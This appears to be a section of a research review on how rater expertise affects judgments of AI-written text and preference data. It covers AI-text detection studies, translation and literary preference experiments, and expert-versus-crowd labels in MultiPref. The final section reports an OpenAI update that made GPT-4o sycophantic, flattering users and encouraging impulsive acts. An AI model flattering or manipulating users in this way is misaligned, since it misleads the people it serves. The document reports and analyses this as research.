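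Nine people read the first batch, for which GPT-4o had written the machine articles. Four were novices, who either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. The five experts used them at least weekly, including for writing tasks such as editing, and most worked as editors, writers or proofreaders. On average, the experts flagged 92.7 percent of the AI articles and 4.0 percent of the human ones. The novices flagged 56.7 and 51.7 percent. In terms of sensitivity:

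Experts: d′ = z(0.927) − z(0.040) ≈ 1.45 + 1.75 = 3.2

Novices: d′ = z(0.567) − z(0.517) ≈ 0.17 − 0.04 ≈ 0.1

These values are only illustrative because they come from group averages rather than each person's rates. The experts and novices had similar response criteria (c is about 0.15 for the experts and −0.11 for the novices), so the gap between them is almost entirely in sensitivity.

A gap this wide would produce a lot of disagreement. If everyone's errors are independent, two experts would give the same answer on 89 percent of the articles, an expert and a novice on 52 percent, and two novices on 50 percent. Someone who saw only the labels from a pool of experts and novices might conclude that authorship was a matter of opinion.

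The novices did not realise that they were guessing, and their confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5, against 4.4 for the experts. They noticed vocabulary, grammar and tone, as the experts did, but misjudged what these features meant. They took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The novices expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but people make more mistakes. They also attributed neutral writing to AI, so they flagged a lot of human journalism.

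Over all five batches, the experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 percent of their explanations, sentence structure in 36 percent, grammar and punctuation in 25 percent, originality in 24 percent and quotations in 22 percent. Readers need more than a word list to spot some of these clues. For example, one expert suspected an article because everyone quoted in it spoke in the same style as the article itself.

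How Russell and colleagues chose their experts affects how to interpret the results. In a pilot, one of five participants, who edited AI text every day, did almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar experience and tested them on five of the hardest articles. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch, where four of them reached the required 90 percent. So six of the eleven people with the right background did not qualify as experts. The experts' 92.7 percent also comes from the same batch that the researchers used to choose them, which must inflate the figure somewhat, and the researchers did not screen the novices this way.

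The experts' later work is better evidence, because the 240 articles in the other four batches were new to them. Pooling their individual answers on those articles gives a hit rate of 85.5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 6.2 percent, for a d′ of about 2.6. The experts still did far better than the novices had on the first batch. But the novices did not read the later batches, and five experts are too few to show how common the skill is.

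A majority vote among the five experts was wrong on one article out of 300, while the best single expert was wrong on 12. Voting helped this much because the experts relied on different clues. Only one of them noticed the names that models favour, such as Emily or Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63 percent of GPT-4o's articles. Another focused on whether quotations sounded natural, and another on how the article flowed. Pooling novices would help much less, since they tended to share misconceptions.

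### When the model changes

One of the five experts flagged 87, 100 and 93 percent of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17 percent of those written by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. The figure fell to zero in the last batch, for which Russell and colleagues had instructed o1-pro to avoid the clues that the experts looked for. The expert had been treating contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them freely.

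This was partly a change in criterion. On the first o1-pro batch, the expert flagged five AI articles and no human ones. After the usual correction for zero counts, that gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 1.5, which means the expert could still distinguish AI from human articles to some extent but was very reluctant to call anything machine-written. Testing this expert only on human articles would have revealed almost no errors.

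Another expert, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 80 percent of the articles Claude wrote but also flagged 30 percent of the human ones. Three others who had not used Claude caught at least 97 percent of its articles. Most of the group could therefore apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar model, but those who relied on a few surface clues were more prone to error. All of the models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may write differently.

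A written list of clues did not capture everything the experts knew. The researchers compiled the experts' clues into a guide and had GPT-4o use it to detect AI articles. With the guide and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o caught 78 percent of the AI articles overall but only one of the 30 disguised ones, which is unsurprising because o1-pro had used the same guide to disguise them. The experts' majority vote caught all 30, so they must have been responding to something the guide missed or described too loosely. The researchers did not test the guide on novices.

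Detection is easier when nobody tries to hide the use of AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters independently looked for AI-written answers in an online survey. They did well and agreed with each other (alpha of 0.718), which the researchers attributed to respondents pasting in answers without trying to evade detection.

### Experience without feedback

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) found no sign that the people who use AI most are the best at spotting AI text, as we would expect if people learned to spot it by using AI. Their participants were 254 native speakers of Czech, most of them young and university-educated.

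The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of texts from a broad Czech corpus and asked it to continue in the same style. They paired about 100 words of each model continuation with about 100 words of the real continuation. Each participant judged 17 pairs, saying which text was easier to read, which one a human had written, and how sure they were on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer after every pair or to get their results only at the end.

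People who got immediate feedback were right 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for those who did not. These shares correspond to d′ values of about 0.55 and 0.19, using the formula for choices between two items, d′ = √2 × z(share correct). In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent with each pair and more than doubled over the session. The group without feedback did not improve. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence that training works than the comparison of editors and novices, but the trained participants still got about a third of the pairs wrong.

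Participants learned, at least in part, how to interpret a difference they could already perceive. They found the human text easier to read in only about 30 percent of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. That assumption misled them, and feedback weakened it. Several people who received no feedback were wrong so consistently that reversing their answers would have improved their scores. Milička and colleagues attribute this to fundamentally flawed strategies.

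Without feedback, people were also less accurate when they felt more certain, and at the highest level of confidence they were right less than half the time. People in the feedback group were highly accurate when they were highly confident. The two groups were about equally confident on average, so weighting raters' votes by their stated confidence would improve the data from the feedback group but worsen the data from the group without feedback.

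How often participants used AI, which they reported on an eight-point scale, did not significantly predict accuracy in either group. This is compatible with the expert editors' success, because Milička and colleagues asked how often people used AI but not what they used it for. Someone who gets recipes from a chatbot every day has little reason to study its prose, whereas an editor who repairs AI drafts regularly sees where they go wrong. One of the four novices in the American experiment used AI daily, but worked in finance and operations and did not use it for writing.

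The tasks were also very different. A 700-word article has room for a tidy conclusion or a set of suspiciously uniform quotations, but a 100-word text hardly does. In the Czech experiment GPT-4o was imitating a particular human text, but in the American one it was writing from a title in something closer to its default style. Russell and colleagues also kept only the experienced recruits who did well. Averaging in the six who failed to qualify would have made the effect of experience look smaller.

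The Czech result is also not precise enough to rule out some benefit from frequent use. In the group without feedback, the 95 percent confidence interval includes differences of up to a factor of about 2.7 in the odds of a correct answer between the two ends of the scale. This could be, for example, the difference between being right 55 percent of the time and 76 percent of the time. But the interval excludes a gap as large as the one between the editors and the novices.

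Professional experience can also create false expectations. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which teachers tried to tell AI-written essays from essays by students learning English. Both new and experienced teachers were overconfident. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but could not classify weak essays correctly, perhaps because they did not expect a model to write badly on purpose.

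### Sharper perception or more suspicion

A person who becomes more suspicious will catch more AI output without perceiving anything new. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, measured sensitivity and response criterion separately. Their 664 participants included 283 "super-recognizers", people who score far above average on face recognition tests.

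The training took about five minutes. Participants looked at AI-made faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each, and looked at the faults again. In the main test, they saw one face at a time and said whether it was real. Different people took the trained and untrained versions. A hit means calling an AI-made face "not real", and a positive c means reluctance to do so:

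| Participants | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Ordinary people without training had a negative d′, meaning they called real faces fake more often than AI-made ones. One explanation is that generated faces tend to be closer to the average face and so look familiar. Training brought ordinary participants only up to chance. Super-recognizers started at chance and scored clearly above it after training.

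Hit rates alone overstate how much the training helped. Among ordinary participants, hits rose by 20 percentage points. Rates reconstructed from the average d′ and c suggest that the change in criterion alone would have added about 13 points, and the change in sensitivity alone only 7 or 8. They also suggest that trained participants called about 51 percent of real faces fake, up from 46 percent. For super-recognizers, the two changes contributed about equally, and false alarms hardly changed.

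The researchers also showed other participants a real face and an AI-made one side by side and asked which was not real. Being more suspicious of every face doesn't help with this task, which is also closer to what preference raters do. Training raised accuracy from 42 to 48 percent for ordinary participants and from 54 to 64 percent for super-recognizers. The gains in d′ were a little over half as large as with single faces.

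Some of the improvement may have come from taking more care. In the single-face test, ordinary participants spent 3.0 seconds on a face after training, compared with 1.6 seconds without it, and super-recognizers spent 4.3 seconds compared with 2.2. Gray and colleagues argue that speed doesn't explain the super-recognizers' advantage, because a further control group was just as slow and did no better than the fast one. But that argument is about the difference between the groups, and training could still have worked partly by getting people to look longer. Among the trained ordinary participants, those who took longer were more sensitive.

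Training helped super-recognizers and the other group by a similar amount. The researchers think super-recognizers rely on cues other than the faults the training pointed out, because they should have gained less if they were already using those faults. Their advantage in detecting AI-made faces didn't come from this training or any earlier teaching, so when one rater notices more than another, the reason may be aptitude rather than experience.

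*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a randomised experiment with 184 people. The trained group's accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points after a short session, ending 2.8 points above that of an untrained group. But the trained participants got better at identifying synthetic faces and worse at identifying real ones, which again suggests that training made them more suspicious.

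Suspicion also complicates the results of *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments, most of which were written by six language models. People used sliders to rate how likely a human was to have written each fragment and, separately, how legitimate the news seemed. Ratings for human and machine text overlapped almost completely. People who reported more familiarity with fake news, which the researchers call domain expertise, were more accurate about whether a human had written the text (r = 0.35).

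That correlation accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in accuracy, and it may not reflect better perception. About 98 percent of the fragments were machine-written, so anyone who distrusted everything would score well. Loth and colleagues found a cluster of "Skeptics" who gave low ratings to text of every origin, and people familiar with fake news might be more sceptical in the same way. The published counts are also inconsistent, because the reported 1,054 participants, judging at least five fragments each, would have produced more than 5,000 judgments.

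The same study found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, when people increasingly defaulted to "fake". If that pattern holds for preference work, a rater's criterion could shift within one sitting, even if the rater's knowledge stays the same.

### From authorship to quality

People who know a subject well can still struggle to recognise AI writing about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on telling AI content from human work, includes a study in which eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty recognising AI-written abstracts in their own field. In another study, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones, a d′ of roughly 0.5. People also seem able to recognise AI writing without being experts in its subject. Russell and colleagues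 noticed that factual accuracy was not an important clue for their expert editors, who read about topics ranging from baseball mud to penguins.

People can also notice poor quality without recognising its source. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers, who read at least a dozen books a year, compare professional and AI translations of long excerpts from recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. The readers correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 cases. But when they highlighted bad wording in one short passage at a time, they marked 101 words per thousand in the AI translations and 43 in the human ones.

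These readers' highlights show that they noticed many flaws, but they did poorly on the authorship test because they misjudged what the flaws implied. Those who cited popular beliefs, such as that AI uses a lot of em-dashes and avoids swearing, did no better than chance. Readers who pointed to a flat voice or tone were mostly wrong, because they found a human translation mechanical and attributed it to a machine. Authorship tests may therefore underestimate how much raters notice about quality. The experiment included no novices, so it can't show whether less practised readers would have marked the same passages.

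### Translation errors

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a comparison across 11 languages in which crowdworkers rated machine translations higher than professional translators did and edited them very little. The researchers who ran the comparison argued that people without translation training might not notice the subtle differences that make one version better. Reluctance to do extra work could also explain why the crowdworkers edited so little, but it less easily explains their higher ratings.

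Novices can miss merits as well as flaws. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), crowdworkers gave low ranks to human translations that paraphrased the original, apparently because literal versions are easier to check. Professional translators recognized that the paraphrases were correct and ranked them above every machine translation. A model trained on the crowdworkers' rankings as preference data would have learned to translate word for word.

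Rater expertise can change what researchers conclude about a whole technology. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that machine translation of Chinese news into English had reached human parity. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) points out that they relied on bilingual crowdworkers, gave little detail about the workers' linguistic expertise and reported no figures for agreement between them. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professionals later marked individual errors in the output of newer systems, and human translations came first by a large margin.

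Translation also helps separate skill at reading from knowledge. A person who reads only English can judge an English translation as prose but can't check it against the original. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) had two kinds of expert compare paragraphs from Google Translate with paragraphs from human translators. Creative writers and copy editors worked from the English alone, while literary translators were fluent in both languages. Both groups strongly preferred the human versions. Expertise in English prose was evidently enough to reject much of the machine output of the time. It would not be enough to catch a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the original, and fluent mistakes are likely to make up a larger share of errors as models write better.

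### Factual and coding errors

Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when an answer was wrong, especially on a familiar subject. One relied instead on the feeling that something "was a weird way to say it", which can reveal a mistake only if the mistake affects the wording.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) checked AI feedback on statistics exams and divided the errors into those that students would easily identify and those that they would struggle to identify. A student will probably realise that the model was wrong to reject 0.30 euros because it expected 30 cents, but may believe a well-phrased false explanation of a statistical concept. The researchers made this division themselves and did not measure which errors students caught.

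In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten scholars assessed AI answers to questions about research in their fields. All ten pointed out incorrect answers without being asked to, and five were concerned about plausible statements that would mislead non-experts. In one incorrect answer, the model contrasted older and newer studies in generic terms and missed the methodological advance that separated them. A copy editor would find nothing wrong with such an answer. No non-experts took part, however, so the study did not test whether they would be misled. Few studies directly compare how well experts and novices find the same factual or coding errors in the output of recent models.

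Professional developers and novices differ in how often they check code, as well as in what they know about it. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of people who program by instructing an AI, about 45 percent of professional developers said they always check the code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure how many errors anyone found, but it suggests that novices miss some flaws because they don't look for them.

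In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied what beginners do once they know there is a flaw. They followed 917 students in an introductory course who used an AI assistant to write short programs. Whenever the assistant produced a correct program, the researchers' software swapped in a version with a subtle bug, ran it, and showed the student that it had failed. Students often responded by editing the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed than when the failure came from a badly worded request. So beginners can repair at least some errors they might not have found on their own.

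A rater comparing two answers doesn't usually see a failed test, and running the code might not produce one. In the database example, the function with the injection flaw returns the right customer for almost any name the novice is likely to try. A search for O'Brien would probably fail, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text in the database command too early. A security engineer would recognise this as a sign of the injection flaw, but a novice might conclude that the function just can't handle apostrophes.

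## How expertise changes which output is preferred

Raters who notice more differences between outputs may still prefer the same ones as other raters. In Olive's tests, trained listeners distinguished between loudspeakers much better than untrained listeners, but both groups ranked them in essentially the same order. Testing whether expertise changes preferences requires showing experts and non-experts the same outputs, which researchers have rarely done with AI text. In the clearest comparison, which used literary prose, the two groups leaned in opposite directions.

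### Trained and general readers of literary prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares passages by 28 writers from leading American universities with passages by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the writers had earned or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. Each passage imitated the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. Writers and models received the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the scene. This produced 150 pairs, each with a human and an AI version of the same scene.

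The 28 writers then served as the trained readers, though none judged their own work. Three of them and 19 general readers read each pair. The general readers came from a group of 516 college graduates recruited online in the United States and Britain. Readers chose the better-written passage without knowing who or what had written either, and explained their choice in two or three sentences. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the version closer to it in style.

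On quality, the odds ratio for choosing the AI text was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers, where 1 would mean no preference. These figures look like preferences of almost eight to one and almost two to one. The actual preferences were milder, because each judgment enters the statistical model twice, once for the passage the reader chose and once for the passage the reader rejected. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, the odds ratio is

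OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

Taking square roots and converting back to probabilities shows that trained readers chose the AI text about 27 percent of the time and general readers about 57 percent.

Random error alone can't explain that difference. If general readers had shared the trained readers' preferences but voted carelessly, their share would have moved from 27 percent towards 50 percent but not past it. The 95 percent confidence interval for general readers runs from about 55 to 59 percent. A New York Times quiz in 2026 had a similar result. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI text.

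General readers did disagree with one another a great deal. Their kappa on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for trained readers. Two trained readers agreed on roughly 77 percent of pairs, and two general readers on 55 percent. By the standard formula for averaging judgments, the combined vote of about eight general readers would be as reproducible as one trained reader's vote. Unlike with the loudspeakers, though, pooling would only make the general readers' preference for AI text look firmer, without bringing the two groups into agreement.

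The groups also disagreed about the models. When judging quality, trained readers chose Claude's passages 43 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's and Gemini's 19 percent each. General readers chose Claude's 60 percent of the time, GPT-4o's 62 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. A developer comparing Claude with GPT-4o would see a large difference in the trained readers' votes and almost none in the general readers'.

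The groups differed in pay as well as training. Trained readers received $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but trained readers still had more reason to read slowly, and people who skim may prefer smooth prose regardless of their education.

For the second part of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 living authors. They made a separate model for each author and left out the passages they wanted it to imitate. Trained readers now preferred the AI text. The table gives the share of judgments in which each group chose it:

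| AI text and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% |

The trained readers' new preference on quality is modest. The confidence interval runs from 52 to 64 percent, and their 270 votes cover only 30 AI passages. The comparison was also uneven, because the models had trained on books from writers' whole careers, while the human writers received 20 excerpts in their prompt. Still, the trained readers evidently had no fixed objection to machine-written prose, at least when they weren't told that a machine had written it.

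### What clichés explain

Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had removed stylistic habits that trained readers disliked. They scored every passage from 0 to 1 with Pangram, an AI detector, which flagged 97 percent of the prompted AI passages, 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, the odds that trained readers preferred a passage for its quality were about 7.5 times lower if it scored 1 than if it scored 0.

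That result adds little to the finding that trained readers preferred human text. The detector was right so often that its score is effectively a "human" or "AI" label, and comparing human and AI passages directly gives the same factor of 7.5. The researchers had to examine the text itself to learn why trained readers disliked detectable text.

The researchers asked a Claude model to list the clichés in each passage. Two of them then checked the lists separately and kept only the phrases that both considered clichés. Cliché density is the percentage of a passage's words that fall in those phrases. The researchers estimated how strongly it was related to the detector's score and to readers' choices, and used the product of the two relationships to calculate that clichés could account for 16.4 percent of the detectability effect. Three measured features of the text, including cliché density,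 together accounted for 25.4 percent.

About three quarters of the effect therefore remains unexplained. Some of it may come from flaws that nobody counted, such as strained metaphors and over-explanation, which trained readers often complained about. Some may come from differences in taste or a dislike of anything that seems machine-made. Even the 16.4 percent is an uncertain estimate of the effect of clichés, because passages full of them probably have other faults too. A better test would remove the clichés from some passages, change nothing else, and ask readers again.

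After fine-tuning, the share of the detectability effect that clichés accounted for fell to 1.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers took this as a sign that fine-tuning removes the artificial style rather than hiding it. But only about one of the 30 fine-tuned passages triggered the detector, so there was hardly any detectability effect left to explain.

### Flaws, tastes or suspicion

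Trained readers may have rejected the prompted AI text because they saw flaws that general readers missed, because they had different tastes, or because they guessed that a machine had written it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study, offers some evidence on all three explanations. It used the same 28 trained readers and a similar design, so it isn't an independent replication, but it compared the readers' explanations closely. For each pair, it took the majority vote of three trained readers and, separately, of five general readers from a pool of 131. Trained majorities preferred the prompted AI text on 17 percent of pairs and general majorities on 56 percent, so the two groups must have chosen opposite winners on at least 39 percent.

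The explanations suggest that trained readers noticed more than general readers. Their explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for general readers, and more often pointed to particular lines. General readers tended to say that a passage flowed well or was moving without explaining why. Trained readers also independently identified the same faults. When three of them compared a human's imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte with GPT-4o's, two objected to a simile about an overcooked spaghetti noodle and two objected to a simile about tarot cards.

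General readers probably noticed the noodle, but they may have found it funny or not thought about it. Explanations also reflect effort and skill at explaining, and the trained readers were better paid and taught writing to undergraduates.

In other cases, readers from both groups noticed the same feature but judged it by different standards. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. When a fine-tuned model imitated Tulathimutte, a trained reader praised the narrator's distinctive voice and internet slang, while a general reader found the conversational manner hard to follow and preferred the simpler human-written version.

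The writers may have learned some of their taste in training. One said in an interview that MFA courses steer students towards a particular, slightly odd way of writing. The human passages came from the same group of writers as the trained readers, who might have been favouring a style they had all learned. The two groups' tastes still overlapped, since both liked GPT-4o's work more after fine-tuning. On quality, trained readers preferred it 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 58 percent after, while general readers went from 62 to 70 percent. The sets of authors were not identical, but the changes from fine-tuning evidently mattered much more to trained readers.

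Suspicion of AI is the hardest explanation to test because raters recorded which passage was better and why, but not whether they thought a machine had written one of them. The researchers didn't reveal the sources during the judging, but the writers had reason to guess. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention that some writers refused to take part because the study came from AI researchers, so those who accepted may well have expected to read AI text. Several also believed they could recognise it, and one said afterwards that "you want to always be picking the person". The complaints about noodles and tarot cards don't rule out suspicion, because a reader who has identified an AI passage can still cite its similes as the reason for rejecting it.

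Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained readers' judgments of quality and style were strongly correlated for prompted text (0.64) and less so for fine-tuned text (0.39), while general readers' correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. They suggest that trained readers detected an "AI-ness" in the prompted passages and rated them lower on both questions because of it. However, readers could also rate a passage full of clichés low on both without suspecting AI. In Ferstler and colleagues' translation experiment, avid readers marked many more faults in AI text than in human text, although they were not much better than chance at identifying the AI text.

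Suspicion that a text was written by AI is unlikely to explain the whole difference between trained and general readers. Trained readers were shocked to learn that the fine-tuned text was AI-written, so they apparently had not recognised much of it as AI. Yet they chose it on quality 12 percentage points less often than general readers did, which suggests some remaining difference in perception or taste. The gap was 30 points for prompted text, and both suspicion and obvious flaws could have contributed to the additional 18 points. The data do not show how much each contributed.

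Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers a few weeks after the judging. Each writer reviewed ten pairs in which AI text had beaten their own work and five in which they had chosen AI text over another writer's. One felt "pretty horrified". Another worried about having looked mainly for readability and passed over something more original, which suggests that trained readers do not always vote by the standards they endorse on reflection. The interviews covered only pairs that the AI had won, so they don't show why the same people had usually rejected prompted AI text. The writers also knew by then which passages were AI-made, which could have changed how they remembered their reasons.

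### A preference model for each reader

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for differences in standards across a much larger body of fiction. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, range of topics and how much the sentiment varied.

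They then built a separate model of each reader's preferences. They combined the reader's scores for each story into one total, paired stories with different totals, and subtracted one story's features from the other's to get 17 differences per pair. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict from those differences which story the reader had scored higher. The researchers measured how much each feature helped the forest separate the reader's preferred stories from the others. A clustering algorithm then sorted the readers into two groups using only each reader's 17 importance values.

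The groups largely matched the readers' backgrounds. One was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and sentiment. An importance value doesn't show whether a reader preferred more or less of a feature, so the researchers inferred that from the stories each group favoured. Lay readers seemed to like elaborate sentences in prose that was still easy to read. Experts favoured stories with more varied themes and a less cheerful tone.

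Marco and colleagues conclude that such differences help explain why some studies find that AI fiction beats human fiction and others find the opposite. This fits the explanations that readers gave in the creative-writing experiments. The datasets themselves are weaker evidence, because the experts and the lay readers judged different stories:

| Dataset | Readers | AI and human stories |
|---|---|---|
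| SLM | 68 business students | 61 AI and 61 human film synopses |
| HANNA | 10 crowdworkers | 960 AI and 96 human |
| Confederacy | 10 literature students | 60 AI and 5 human |
| TTCW | 7 critics and writers | 36 AI, and 12 human from *The New Yorker* |
| Pron vs Prompt | 6 critics | 120 AI, and 60 by the novelist Patricio Pron |

The business students preferred the AI text in 58 percent of comparisons, and the TTCW readers in 2 percent. But the students compared synopses by a small language model with synopses by average writers, while the TTCW readers compared stories by older chatbots with stories published in *The New Yorker*. We don't know how either group would have judged the texts the other group read.

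The same problem affects the importance values. Suppose the *New Yorker* stories have more varied sentiment than the AI stories. Sentiment will then help predict the choices of anyone who prefers the *New Yorker* stories, even someone who likes them for their dialogue. The two groups also answered different questions. The business students rated stories on five scales, including readability and understandability, which the researchers added together. The TTCW readers answered 14 yes-or-no questions based on a test of creativity. Readability was bound to matter more in the students' totals because it was part of them.

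Differences between the datasets can't explain the whole pattern, however. The two lay groups read different kinds of story but ended up mostly in the same cluster, as did the two groups of critics. The literature students were spread across both clusters, although they all worked with one dataset. The student result is limited evidence, because only two students rated each story and each student's model is therefore based on about 13 stories.

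Even with better data, this method could not distinguish readers who miss a feature from readers who notice it but don't care about it. If rhetorical variety doesn't help predict a reader's choices, either explanation is possible.

### Expert and crowd labels for chatbot answers

MultiPref, the open dataset of chatbot comparisons described earlier, avoids much of this difficulty because both groups judged the same answers. It has 10,461 comparisons among six models, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used it to compare expert labels with crowd labels. "Expert" here means only that the rater holds a relevant graduate degree. A chemistry degree may help someone check an answer about chemistry, but it doesn't necessarily make them a better judge of prose or practiced at evaluating chatbots.

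With only two labels from each group, there is often no majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of items. An analyst can break these splits with a fixed rule, but experts and crowdworkers then named opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 percent of items, depending on the rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2 percent, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

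Jha considers 9.2 percent a floor because items on which raters are unanimous tend to be easier. It is not a floor for the effect of expertise, though, since random error also produces opposite verdicts. Suppose that all four raters come from the same pool and that each votes for the better answer with probability p. If we divide them into two pairs and keep only the cases where both pairs are unanimous, the share in which the pairs name opposite winners is

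2p²(1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]²

The repeated chatbot comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied a p of about 0.8. That gives a reversal rate of 11 percent, slightly higher than the rate Jha found between experts and crowdworkers. The calculation leaves out ties and assumes that every item is equally hard, but it shows that raters with no difference in expertise could produce this many reversals.

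To separate the effect of expertise from chance, we would need to know how often two unanimous pairs of experts, or two unanimous pairs of crowdworkers, contradict each other. Jha doesn't report this, and MultiPref can't supply it directly because it has only two labels from each pool per item. The data would allow a simpler check. If expertise matters, an expert and a crowdworker should disagree more often than either two experts or two crowdworkers do. Jha reports only the rate for two experts.

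Jha's other comparison provides a very rough substitute. For MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, its creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. Two groups with some claim to expertise therefore contradicted each other almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did. The items and models were different, and the figure rests on only about 21 reversals, but it gives no reason to think that experts and crowdworkers disagree unusually often.

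Jha also found that disagreement was about as common when the two models differed greatly in quality as when they were closely matched. This counts slightly against the idea that the groups diverged mainly on near-ties. But a strong model can give a poor answer, so the models' overall quality is a weak guide to how close two particular answers are.

Some published figures hint at a systematic difference. Three language models that Jha used as judges agreed with the crowd labels 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert labels. If the two groups differed only by equal amounts of random error, the judges should have agreed with both equally. The experts' labels may have had more random error, or the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data. Jha raises the training-data explanation but could not test it.

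Although experts and crowdworkers disagreed over individual items, they ranked MultiPref's six models identically. A model's rank depends on its average over thousands of comparisons, where contradictory votes cancel out unless they consistently favour one model. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so most were wide enough to keep the order the same despite these changes. Jha estimates a 38 percent chance that the closest pair would swap places.

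On a larger leaderboard, more models fit into the same range, so the gaps between them shrink while the changes from switching raters stay the same size. Jha estimates that the chance of at least one swap is 28 percent with six models, 86 percent with ten and above 99.9 percent with 20. The chance must rise as the gaps shrink, but the exact figures are doubtful because they assume evenly spaced models. Jha supports the six-model estimate by resampling the real data, which also gives 28 percent. However, Jha's formula gives about 60 percent with the leaderboard's actual gaps, so the match may be a coincidence.

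The changes in win rates also include random error. If each of the six models appeared equally often, two sets of labels from the same pool would typically give win rates about 1 point apart. The observed change of 1.9 points is larger, which is another hint of a real difference between the groups, although a few unusual raters who labelled many items could have the same effect. Random changes of 1 point would still almost certainly reorder a leaderboard of 20 models, so if a large leaderboard changed after a developer replaced crowdworkers with experts, that alone would not show that expertise was responsible.

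A stable leaderboard also offers little reassurance to someone training a reward model, because the model learns from individual comparisons (see "Learning from raters of unequal skill"). Jha suggests that reward models will inherit the differences between rater pools, but tested only judges.

### An update that users liked

Disagreement between experts and users can also affect whether a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged them to act impulsively. Before the release, the results of automatic evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users looked good, but some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

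OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. Three days later it began restoring the previous version. The company now considers the release a mistake and says it should have paid more attention to the testers.

The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written guidelines for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. They may have noticed a change that users missed. Or users may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it, in which case the two groups were applying different standards. Length of exposure may also have mattered, since a compliment that pleases someone in one conversation may irritate them after a week. It isn't clear from OpenAI's account which of these explanations apply.

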